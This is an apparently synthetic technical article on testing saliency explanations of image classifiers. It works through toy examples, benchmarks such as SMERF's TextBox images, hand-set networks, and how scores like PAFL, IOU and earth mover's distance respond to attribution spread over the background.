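# Testing saliency explanations of image classifiers on plain and natural backgrounds

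## What a saliency map claims and why it needs a known answer

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "sink" or "baseball bat". It predicts the class with the highest score. Training on labelled images sets the network's weights, often many millions of them, but reading the weights does not show which part of a particular photograph produced a particular score.

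A saliency method gives every pixel of an input image a score meant to reflect its importance to the classifier's output. The scores form a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap. The score of one pixel, or the total over a region, is called its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a medical use in which a network predicts a condition from a scan and the map shows the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. The map helps the doctor only if it correctly identifies what the network relied on.

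A three-by-three image has seven black pixels (value 0) and two adjacent white pixels (value 1). A toy classifier scores the class "mark" by adding the values a and b at the two white positions and capping the sum at 1, so its score is S = min(1, a + b). Here the sum is 2 and the score is 1. The other seven pixels are not in the formula, so we know before running any saliency method that a map marking one of them is wrong. The capped sum comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show how several methods fail.

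### Ten ways to score a pixel

The simplest method is the Gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measure how fast the score S changes when pixel i changes a little. The map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels). The map is blank for the nine-pixel image because the sum is well above the ceiling, so a small change in either white pixel leaves the score at 1.

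Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivative can change sharply between two images that look identical to people. They reduce the speckle by averaging the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass that computes a network's derivatives. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals, which gives cleaner pictures but can hide pixels that count against the class.

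Other methods try to divide the score among the pixels. Input times Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, so a black pixel, stored as 0, always receives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients needs a reference input x′, often an all-black image. It averages each pixel's derivative along a straight line from the reference to the real image, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the reference. The attributions then add up to S(x) − S(x′). For the toy classifier, the score rises over the first half of the path from black and stays flat over the second, so the average derivative is 0.5 and each white pixel receives 0.5.

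Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP distributes the output score backward through the layers, in proportion to what each unit contributed. Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which distributes only the difference between the score and its value on a reference input. Both methods are closely related to Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that one common form of LRP, the ε rule, equals Input times Gradient when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. They also found that DeepLIFT's results are usually close to those of Integrated Gradients.

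Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and produces one feature map per filter. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. The result has the low resolution of the chosen layer, so software enlarges it to fit the image.

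LIME and SHAP, in their general form, need no derivatives. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches off random patches of the image, records the classifier's score for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Computing them exactly means switching the pixels on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score that each pixel brings. An image has too many pixels to try every order, so practical versions approximate the values. DeepSHAP, for example, averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023).

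The table lists the ten rules and the result each gives for a white pixel of the toy image. The reference is black, and the score is written as a small network, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). In the LRP row, zⱼᵢ is the signal from unit i to unit j, bⱼ is a constant inside unit j, and ε is a small number that keeps the division stable. Δ is a difference from the reference.

| Method | Attribution of pixel i | Each white pixel |
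|---|---|---|
| Gradient | size of ∂S/∂xᵢ | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over noisy copies | practically 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | ∂S/∂xᵢ without negative signals at ReLUs | 0 |
| Input times Gradient | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between x′ and x | 0.5 |
| LRP (ε rule) | Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zⱼᵢ / (Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ + ε), starting from S(x) | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · Δzⱼᵢ / Σₖ Δzⱼₖ, starting from S(x) − S(x′) | 0.5 |
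| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), where wₖ is the average derivative over feature map Aₖ | needs a convolutional layer |
| LIME | slope for patch i in the fitted linear model | 0.5 (all on/off copies, equal weights) |
| SHAP | average change in S when pixel i switches on, over all orders | 0.5 |

For the same image and classifier, the map is either blank or has two bright pixels, depending on the method. Part of the disagreement is about what "important" means. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes a pixel's effect relative to a baseline. The Gradient's zero is correct as a local attribution. This distinction does less to justify the zeros from Input times Gradient and LRP, which are meant to divide a score of 1 among the pixels but here give them nothing.

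### True to the model, or sensible to a person

In the toy case, the formula settles such disputes. For real networks, people have mostly judged maps by eye, which mixes up two questions. The first is whether the marked pixels really drive the model's score, which researchers call faithfulness. The second is whether the model relies on what a person would expect it to. A map that matches human expectations is plausible, but it can still be unfaithful to the model.

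Suppose a second toy classifier learned from images in which the top-left pixel was white whenever the mark was present, and now uses only that pixel. If that pixel is made white in the nine-pixel image, a faithful map highlights the corner, even though this looks wrong. A map of the two middle pixels looks right but misrepresents what the classifier uses. *EvalAttAI* (2023) similarly warns that, for real networks, the explanation that looks more reasonable may misrepresent the features the model uses.

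There is some direct evidence that the regions people look at can differ from those a network uses. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) treats records of where people looked as saliency maps and measures how faithful they are to the networks. They were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps for image classification but highly faithful for object detection, where the network must also locate the objects, so the difference depends on the task. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) also finds that people accept a map that spills over the edges of the object more readily than one that covers too little of it.

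Early saliency papers mostly judged maps by whether they looked plausible. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to match the object's location, and entered their maps in a localisation contest. Smilkov and colleagues said that no ground truth existed, so they checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. But they also acknowledged that scattered pixels might faithfully describe what the network does, in which case a method that removes them makes the map less faithful.

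Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that judging saliency maps by eye can be misleading. They found that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model, and compared these to edge detection, which needs neither a model nor training data. An edge filter's output is therefore a model-free control that a useful saliency method must beat. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute part of the finding because, in their experiments, some of the apparent failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. But they agree that the underlying problem is the lack of correct maps to compare with.

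### The pointing game

The most common substitute for correct maps is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) named in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They took photographs in which people had outlined or boxed the objects, made a map for one object class at a time, and found the map's highest point. They counted a hit if that point fell on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. Later versions keep the map's top-scoring pixels and measure their overlap with the object, commonly by intersection over union (IOU), which is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover.

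In their results, always choosing the centre of the image, without a model or a map, scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC07, a standard set of everyday photographs. LRP scored 68.1% on one of the three networks. Photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle, so a good part of any score on that set requires no information from the model. On the more crowded COCO photographs, the centre scored only 27.7%, against 53.8% for their best method on their best network.

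The pointing game's deeper fault is that it scores a map against the object's outline, which the network may not have used. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, consider a classifier for baseball bats, one of the classes in COCO. People expect it to use the bat, but bats in photographs come with players and gloves, and a network could learn to rely on those instead. The correct saliency map for that network marks the hitter and the glove. The pointing game marks this map wrong because it overlaps little or not at all with the bat's outline, although a peak on the hitter's hands might still count as a hit by luck, because of the 15-pixel margin. Meanwhile, an edge filter that happens to pick out the bat scores a hit even though its map is unrelated to the network.

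The bat is a thought experiment and doesn't show how many real classifiers behave this way, but the original paper suggests that some do. For the word "father", Zhang and colleagues found that the map concentrated on the child, and they read this as a discovery about what the classifier had learned. In another image, the map fell on a faucet, which often appears with a sink, and they listed this as a failure. Both maps may well be faithful. The scoring cannot distinguish a network that relies on the wrong object from a method that marks the wrong pixels.

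Kim and colleagues point out that training data often contain accidental regularities, and that a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting them. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the object is called a shortcut. Because of shortcuts, an accurate classifier isn't necessarily using the object most of the time, so we can't assume that the game's errors average out over thousands of images. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps, so the game is least reliable where people most need the maps. The game also assumes simple reasoning, in which a prediction depends on one object. A network might instead use complex reasoning, such as relying on the glove when a hitter is present and the bat otherwise, which a single outline cannot represent.

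### Getting hold of a known answer

Other checks have related problems. One can remove the top-scoring pixels and see whether the class score drops, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it may drop because the network has never seen images altered this way. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad method from a bad model or a damaged image, so they turned to axioms instead. Axioms rule out some methods but still leave a choice among others. For a score of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

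In the nine-pixel image, people can disagree about how to split the credit between the two white pixels, but the other seven certainly deserve none. To get the same certainty with a trained network, researchers generate artificial images and labels that teach it a rule they chose, then check that it follows the rule. That rule is the model's ground-truth reasoning, and the correct map follows from it. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark SMERF this way.

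The cleanest tests of this kind place simple shapes on a black background, but most people use saliency maps on cluttered photographs, with backgrounds such as grass, crowds and fences. When Kim and colleagues put baseball stadiums behind their shapes, the scores fell. The drop could come from the saliency method, from a model that has begun to use the background, or from how the test is scored. It is also unclear how well a good result on a black background predicts how the method will perform on photographs.

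## Building a test in which the model's reasoning is known

In SMERF, Kim and colleagues recreated the baseball-bat problem with shapes they could control. A letter represents the bat, and two boxes represent the hitter and the glove. Their images, called TextBox, measure 64 by 64 pixels. Each image has a black background and up to three white objects, placed at random without overlapping: the letter A or B, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4.

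The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. Kim and colleagues sort the images into 12 buckets, one for each combination, so two images from the same bucket differ only in where the objects are.

The network receives only images and labels, so it has to learn the rule from how the images are labeled. To teach "1 if the large box is present", the researchers give label 1 to the six buckets with a large box and label 0 to the other six. Half of the four buckets with an A then have label 1, as do half of the four with a B, half of the four without a letter, and half of those with a small box. If every bucket contributes the same number of images, the large box is the only object that predicts the label.

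### Seven rules, and two worked through

Kim and colleagues name their rules after the boxes, which represent things that happen to appear with the real object. FR means full reliance on the boxes, NR means no reliance, and CR means conditional reliance, where one object determines which other object matters. Some rules don't cover every bucket. The letter rule, for example, doesn't apply to images without a letter, so those four buckets are excluded. The last column of the table gives the trained network's lowest accuracy in any bucket.

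| Rule | The label is 1 if | Buckets used | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | the large box is present | 12 | 1.00 |
| Simple-NR | the letter is B | 8 | 1.00 |
| Complex-FR | both boxes are present | 12 | 0.97 |
| Complex-CR1 | with a small box: the large box is present; without: the letter is B | 10 | 0.95 |
| Complex-CR2 | with a large box: the small box is present; without: the letter is B | 10 | 0.91 |
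| Complex-CR3 | with a small box: the letter is B; without: the large box is present | 10 | 0.90 |
| Complex-CR4 | with a large box: the letter is B; without: the small box is present | 10 | 0.92 |

The rule also determines the correct map. The next table shows the correct maps for the rules "1 if the large box is present" and "1 only if both boxes are present". A dash means that the image contains no object of that kind.

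| Bucket | Objects | Large-box rule: label | Mark | Avoid | Both-boxes rule: label | Mark | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| 2, 3 | letter | 0 | – | letter | 0 | – | letter |
| 4 | small box | 0 | – | small box | 0 | – | – |
| 5, 6 | small box, letter | 0 | – | small box, letter | 0 | – | letter |
| 7 | large box | 1 | large box | – | 0 | – | – |
| 8, 9 | large box, letter | 1 | large box | letter | 0 | – | letter |
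| 10 | both boxes | 1 | large box | small box | 1 | both boxes | – |
| 11, 12 | both boxes, letter | 1 | large box | small box, letter | 1 | both boxes | letter |

(Where two buckets share a row, the first has an A and the second a B. The published list of objects to avoid under the both-boxes rule leaves out buckets 8 and 9, but the letter is as irrelevant there as in the others.)

For an image from bucket 11, with both boxes and an A, a good map under the large-box rule marks the large box and leaves the small box and the letter dark. Under the both-boxes rule, the prediction is still 1, but the map should mark the small box as well. The image and the prediction are the same under both rules, so a method that produces the same map for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them.

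### Checking that the network learned the rule

Training may not produce the intended rule, so Kim and colleagues test each network on new images from each bucket separately. They use 500 images per bucket for the first three rules in the table and 400 for the others.

A network could have high overall accuracy while using the wrong rule. For the both-boxes rule, the training set had 2,000 images from each of the nine buckets with label 0 and 6,000 from each of the three with label 1, which balances the labels. A network that detected only the large box would be right on 30,000 of those 36,000 images, or 83%. But it would be wrong on every image in buckets 7, 8 and 9, so checking accuracy in each bucket would reveal the error. Comparing buckets that differ by one object shows whether that object affects the network's answer. Buckets 7 and 10 differ only by the small box, so a network that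 answers 0 in one and 1 in the other is responding to that box.

Some synthetic benchmarks don't check whether the model uses the intended features. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated images of cells in ten classes and designed the correct saliency maps themselves, giving 0.9 to features that distinguish the classes and 0.4 to the rest of the cell. They acknowledge that this choice is subject to human judgement. Their networks classified about 95 to 99% of images correctly, but that accuracy doesn't show whether they used the features marked 0.9.

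The complex rules were harder to teach. Kim and colleagues used 15,000 training images per bucket for the four conditional rules, compared with 2,000 for the simple ones. They also needed a larger network for all five complex rules, because smaller ones did not reach near-perfect accuracy. Comparing simple and complex rules therefore also means comparing two networks, so they repeated the experiments with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard image networks.

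The networks for the simple rules made no mistakes in the check. Across all seven rules, accuracy was 1.00 in 55 of the 72 buckets and below 0.95 in only three.

The worst of those three is bucket 12 under Complex-CR3, with an accuracy of 0.90. Its images contain both boxes and a B. Because the small box is present, the letter determines the label, and the large box should make no difference. Bucket 6 has the small box and the B but no large box, and the network classified all of its images correctly. Adding the irrelevant large box produced 40 mistakes in 400 images. In the other two buckets, the irrelevant object is a B. Adding it to the two boxes lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.91 under Complex-CR2, and adding it to the small box lowered accuracy from nearly 1.00 to 0.92 under Complex-CR4.

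On the images the network got wrong, it didn't follow the rule, so the rule cannot supply the correct map. Researchers can leave those images out. The images it got right are a larger problem, because if the large box flips the prediction in one image out of ten, it probably also shifts the network's score in many of the others. A faithful map would then put some attribution on the large box, and the test would count that as a fault of the saliency method. Accuracy alone doesn't show how large this effect is, but it makes a poor result in these buckets weaker evidence against a method than the same result under a simple rule.

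### The same answers from different networks

Even an accuracy of 1.00 in every bucket does not fully show how the model works. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) connect this to the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information. They trained a network on images designed so that objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but, according to their test, used only the objects at the edge.

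The TextBox buckets vary the objects independently, so the rest of the image doesn't determine the label, and a network that ignores an object can't always be right. But the buckets can't show which part of an object a network uses. One network might respond to the whole large box and another only to two corners ten pixels apart. The correct answer is the same for both if we score a map by adding up all the attribution inside the box, but not if we count overlapping pixels.

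There is also a gap that no number of TextBox images can close, because every object in them is either fully white or absent. Some saliency methods evaluate the network on images in between. Let a be the brightness of the large box and c the brightness of the letter, both from 0 to 1, and compare two scoring formulas:

S₁ = a

S₂ = a + 3ac(1 − c)

The extra term in S₂ is zero whenever c is 0 or 1, so both formulas follow the large-box rule perfectly in all 12 buckets. Integrated Gradients with a black reference fades an image containing both objects in from black, so the letter passes through every shade of grey. At brightness t, the derivative of S₂ with respect to c is 3t(1 − 2t), and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is −0.5. The method assigns 1 to the box and 0 to the letter for S₁, but 1.5 to the box and −0.5 to the letter for S₂.

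The −0.5 is a mistake if the correct map describes how the network treats the images in the test, because the letter never changes the output there. It is correct to give the letter some weight if the map describes the whole function that the network computes, because the letter does matter at intermediate greys. SMERF's ground truth is of the first kind. The formula for S₂ is contrived, and a trained network may contain nothing like it, but training on white shapes doesn't rule it out.

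### Setting the weights by hand

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that evaluators can blame a wrong map on the saliency method alone if the ground truth comes from a model whose workings they can inspect. The drawback is that researchers developed these methods for black-box models.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, use that approach for tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers. They write a rule, choose the weights of a small neural network so that it computes the rule exactly, and derive the correct attributions from the rule. For comparison, they train ordinary networks on the same data.

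In one of their tests, certain inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should receive no attribution. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-set networks but only 0.002 on the trained networks, where the problem was almost undetectable. Lee and colleagues traced it to a normalisation step that Captum applied in a different place from the one DeepLIFT's inventors recommended. Moving the step to the recommended place reduced the error to zero.

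Hand-set networks can also make a method look worse than it would on trained ones. In another test, where one input cancels the effect of another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set networks but only 0.060 on the trained ones, even though the trained networks followed the rule less exactly. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cancellation in their own design drives the derivatives inside the network to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the same job over many units. If so, the higher error comes from the unusual way the hand-set networks were wired.

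XAI-Units also includes images of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but it has no hand-set network for them. The ground truth for these images is a mask covering the object and a three-pixel margin, which allows for edge detection. This mask is correct only if the trained network uses the object. The convolutional networks averaged 86% accuracy on the version of the data that balances objects and backgrounds.

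Hand-set image networks do exist. The one in *AttributionLab* decides which of several colours covers the most pixels, in images with coloured patches on a plain background. For each target colour it contains three detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel. A detector outputs 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 for any other whole number. The network then computes

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

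where the three I's are the detector outputs. An orange pixel with the values (255, 127, 0) gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the blue value is 1 instead of 0, one detector switches off and the result is 2 − 2 = 0. The rest of the network adds up the matching pixels for each colour.

Unlike the trained TextBox networks, this network makes it clear which pixels matter. Every pixel of a patch counts equally, and the background has no effect. The network is also fairly large, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. But training is unlikely to produce a network that treats almost orange the same as no colour at all. Between whole numbers, each detector's response rises to a peak at the target value and then falls, so it has no single slope at the target, where the test needs one. The Gradient method's result there depends on a software convention.

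The design also makes the network awkward for studying backgrounds, because with a photograph behind the patches, it would count any background pixel of exactly the right shade. Zhang and colleagues warn that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased, and they use theirs as a sanity check. If a method is claimed to work for every network of a certain type, it has to work for this one, so the test can refute that claim but can't prove it.

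### Measuring the network instead of trusting the rule

A more recent framework keeps the trained network but no longer assumes that it follows a rule. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with six known parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. They remove one part and record how far the network's score falls:

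gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The drop gⱼ is the part's true importance, and every pixel of the part receives that value. The network's training images include birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird isn't a new kind of image to it.

For their image experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and used ResNet50, a standard network already trained on photographs, retraining only its last layers. Its F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, was 0.89, which is far from perfect. In SMERF, errors on that scale would cast doubt on the correct maps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the errors are harmless here because their test measures what the network does, whether or not its answer is right.

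That holds for the quantity they measure, but removing one part at a time is only one definition of importance. In the toy classifier with the capped sum, S = min(1, a + b), two white pixels give a score of 1, and the score stays at 1 if either of them goes black. Both pixels therefore get an importance of zero, although the score depends only on them. Under the both-boxes rule, removing either box takes the score from 1 to 0, so each box gets full credit and the two credits add up to twice the score. A saliency method that splits the credit evenly would disagree with this ground truth in both cases without misdescribing the network.

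The methods ranked differently depending on the measure. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scored highest, at only 0.38, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.29. On another measure, which tests whether relevant places score higher than randomly chosen ones, LIME led with 0.93, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51, close to chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first cut the image into regions, which separated the bird from the black background. Almost no attribution could then land outside the bird, but LIME still failed to identify the right parts. The researchers caution that because the images are artificial, the results complement rather than replace evaluations in real applications.

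A trained network seems the better choice for testing backgrounds, since the question is about networks that have to pick objects out of clutter. The removal measurement can then correct the weakness in SMERF. For any TextBox image with a large box that should be irrelevant, one can generate the same image without the box and measure how much the score changes. If the score hardly changes, attribution on the large box is an error of the saliency method. If it changes a lot, the network is not following the rule, and the correct map has to be revised.

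### When the evidence is a missing object

Under the large-box rule, the networks predict 0 in buckets 1 to 6 only because there is no large box, and no pixels correspond to that absence. Under the both-boxes rule, an absence is the only reason for the prediction in nine of the twelve buckets.

In tabular data, a missing feature still has its own cell that can receive credit. For the rule "both inputs are true", Lee and colleagues give all the credit to the false input when the other is true. The equivalent case in TextBox is a large box on its own, where the credit would have to go to a small box that isn't there. But tables do not remove the difficulty entirely. Lee and colleagues also built a test around inputs whose zero value carries information, such as a heart rate of 0, and write that these should ideally receive attribution. Yet they define the correct attribution as the change in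 the output when the input is set to 0, which is always zero for an input that is already 0.

Designers who draw the correct maps themselves run into the same problem. Tjoa and Guan's images include a round cell with a coloured border and the same cell with a bar across it. Only the missing bar distinguishes the plain cell from the other, but Tjoa and Guan's map for the plain cell gives the highest value to its border, which both cells have.

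Kim and colleagues don't compute the share of attribution on the relevant object when that object isn't in the image. The score for marking the right object therefore comes from six buckets for the large-box rule and three for the both-boxes rule. Deciding which present objects count as relevant still takes some judgement. An image with only a large box has label 0 under both Complex-FR and Complex-CR2 because the small box is missing. Under Complex-FR there is nothing to mark, but under Complex-CR2 the correct map marks the large box, because its presence makes the small box matter.

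Leaving these images out is reasonable, because it is hard to say what a faithful map of them would look like. In an empty image, a 10 by 10 box could lie in 55 × 55 = 3,025 places, and the answer 0 depends on all of them being empty. The most faithful map might highlight the entire black background evenly.

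## Scoring a map when the background can receive attribution

In a TextBox image with only the large box, the box covers 100 pixels and the background covers the other 3,996. A tiny attribution on each background pixel can therefore add up to more than the whole box receives. Some scores count all of this faint attribution and others ignore it, so the meaning of a drop in the score depends on the formula.

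### One positive number per pixel

A colour image stores three values per pixel, so most saliency methods produce three attributions per pixel, some of which can be negative. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that researchers have not agreed on how to turn these into a single positive number. They tried ten ways and, for each method, reported the one that gave the best result. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, add up only the positive attributions. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, take absolute values and average them over the colours.

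If a pixel's three attributions are 3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, the sum of the positive values is 3, and the sum of the absolute values is 6. The choice of sum matters most where a method leaves speckle of both signs, because the speckle cancels in a signed sum but all of it counts in a sum of absolute values.

Grad-CAM avoids the problem because its map already has one non-negative value per pixel. But Arras and colleagues found that some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere, and they dropped those images. They had little choice, because a share of zero attribution is undefined. The number of dropped images is still worth reporting, since blank maps for hard images could otherwise raise a method's average.

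### Shares and overlaps

Let aᵢ be the attribution of pixel i after this step, P the pixels of the relevant objects, and S the pixels of the irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues use two shares, the primary and secondary attribution focus levels:

PAFL = (sum of aᵢ over P) / (sum of aᵢ over the whole image)

SAFL = (sum of aᵢ over S) / (sum of aᵢ over the whole image)

The background's share of the attribution is 1 − PAFL − SAFL. A map counts as a success if PAFL is above 0.5 and as a failure if SAFL is higher than PAFL. A map that spreads most of its attribution over the background may be neither.

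Arras and colleagues call the PAFL formula relevance mass accuracy; Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) call it importance mass accuracy in *XAI-TRIS*; and Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it the inside-total relevance ratio. Arras and colleagues also compute it with a mask that covers every object in the image, relevant or not. They use the result, PAFL + SAFL, as a weak check that the attribution is on the objects at all.

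Overlap scores look only at the order of the pixels. Let k be the number of pixels in P, and T the k pixels with the highest attribution:

precision = |T ∩ P| / k

IOU = |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

Here |T ∩ P| is the number of pixels in both sets and |T ∪ P| the number in at least one. Arras and colleagues call the precision relevance rank accuracy. Since T and P are the same size, IOU equals precision / (2 − precision), and the two scores always rank maps of the same image in the same order. Their thresholds differ, though: an IOU of 0.5 requires two thirds of the top pixels to be on the object. (Kim and colleagues blur the map slightly before they pick the top pixels for IOU, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)

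Arras and colleagues say that, unlike IOU, neither PAFL nor their rank accuracy requires a map to cover the whole object, but this is only partly true of rank accuracy. Suppose a map gives 1 to a 5 by 5 corner of the large box, 0.002 to the rest of the box and 0.001 to the background. The top 100 pixels are then exactly the box, and precision is 1. If the rest of the box gets 0.001 and the background 0.002, background pixels fill the other 75 places and precision falls to 0.25. PAFL only changes from 0.86 to 0.76. Faint attribution usually has no effect on the overlap scores, but it can decide the result when a map marks only part of an object.

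### Raising the background in a toy example

Kim and colleagues compare PAFL and IOU on a made-up map with a relevant object A and an irrelevant object B. Each pixel of A gets 1, each pixel of B gets 0.8, and each background pixel gets 0.001. A has 247 pixels, and the published scores imply that B has about 100. In a 64 by 64 image, the total attribution is

247 × 1 + 100 × 0.8 + 3,749 × 0.001 ≈ 331

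so PAFL is 247/331 = 0.75 and SAFL is 80/331 = 0.24. The top 247 pixels are exactly those of A, so IOU is 1. Kim and colleagues use the example against IOU, which does not register B at all even though B gets nearly as much attribution per pixel as A. IOU also depends on the cut-off. If T contained 347 pixels, it would include B, and IOU would be 247/347 = 0.71.

PAFL has the opposite weakness. Kim and colleagues show that PAFL and SAFL both approach zero when a background pixel gets more attribution than an object pixel, but much weaker background attribution is enough to lower them. The first row of the table is the published example, and the other rows are new calculations using the same formulas.

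| Map | PAFL | SAFL | Background's share | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 0.8, background at 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Background raised to 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Background raised to 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1 |
| B raised to 2.64, background at 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 100 background pixels raised to 1.84, the rest at 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

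PAFL is already below the threshold for success when the background is at a twentieth of A's level. At a tenth of A's level, the background receives more than half of all attribution. A still ranks first in both maps, and a viewer could easily pick it out in the heatmap.

Three of these maps have a PAFL of 0.48. One has faint attribution across the whole background. The other two would mislead a user, because B or a patch of background is brighter than A. A lower PAFL on a photograph can therefore come from faint attribution spread over the background or from a map that highlights the wrong region.

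PAFL and IOU together distinguish these cases. If PAFL falls while IOU stays high, the extra attribution is faint and A still ranks above it. If both fall, something else ranks above at least part of A, and SAFL helps show whether it is another object or the background. IOU is needed because PAFL and SAFL are the same for the haze and for the bright patch. A high PAFL with a low IOU usually means the map marks only part of the object.

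The treatment of signs can matter as much as the background itself. Suppose half the background pixels get 0.05 and the other half −0.05. PAFL is 0.48 with absolute values, as in the table, 0.59 with only positive attribution, and 0.76 if the signs cancel. The same map therefore fails or passes depending on how signs are treated, which is easy to overlook in a paper.

### Distance and size

The scores so far treat a background pixel next to the object like one at the far edge of the image. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues also use the earth mover's distance, which treats attribution as a pile of earth. They scale the map and the correct region to the same total and compute the cheapest way to turn one into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance in pixels:

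EMD score = 1 − (lowest cost) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance in a 64 by 64 image is about 89 pixels. Suppose a map spreads half its attribution evenly over the large box and puts the other half on a single spot outside. PAFL is 0.5 wherever the spot is. If the average distance from the spot to the box's pixels is 9 pixels, the EMD score is 1 − 0.5 × 9/89 = 0.95. If the average distance is 60 pixels, the score is 0.66. Faint attribution all over the background also lowers the EMD score, but attribution close to the object lowers it only slightly, so maps that are merely blurred lose little.

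Clark and colleagues chose the score partly because it only lightly penalizes a map for leaving out some of the correct pixels. In their example, a map that marks only part of a shape scores better than one that traces its outline.

Relative importance corrects for the size of the object:

relative importance = (mean attribution in the region) / (mean attribution over the whole image)

Relative importance is PAFL divided by the object's share of the image area. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compute it for bounding boxes. Clark and colleagues use it for a translucent watermark that they added to photographs of cats and dogs. In images without the watermark, the area where it would appear scored about 1, meaning its pixels got about as much attribution as the average pixel. In images with the watermark, the score was about 2. Faint attribution spread over the background lowers relative importance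 in the same proportion as PAFL. For object A, relative importance falls from 12.4 to 8.0 when the background rises to 0.05.

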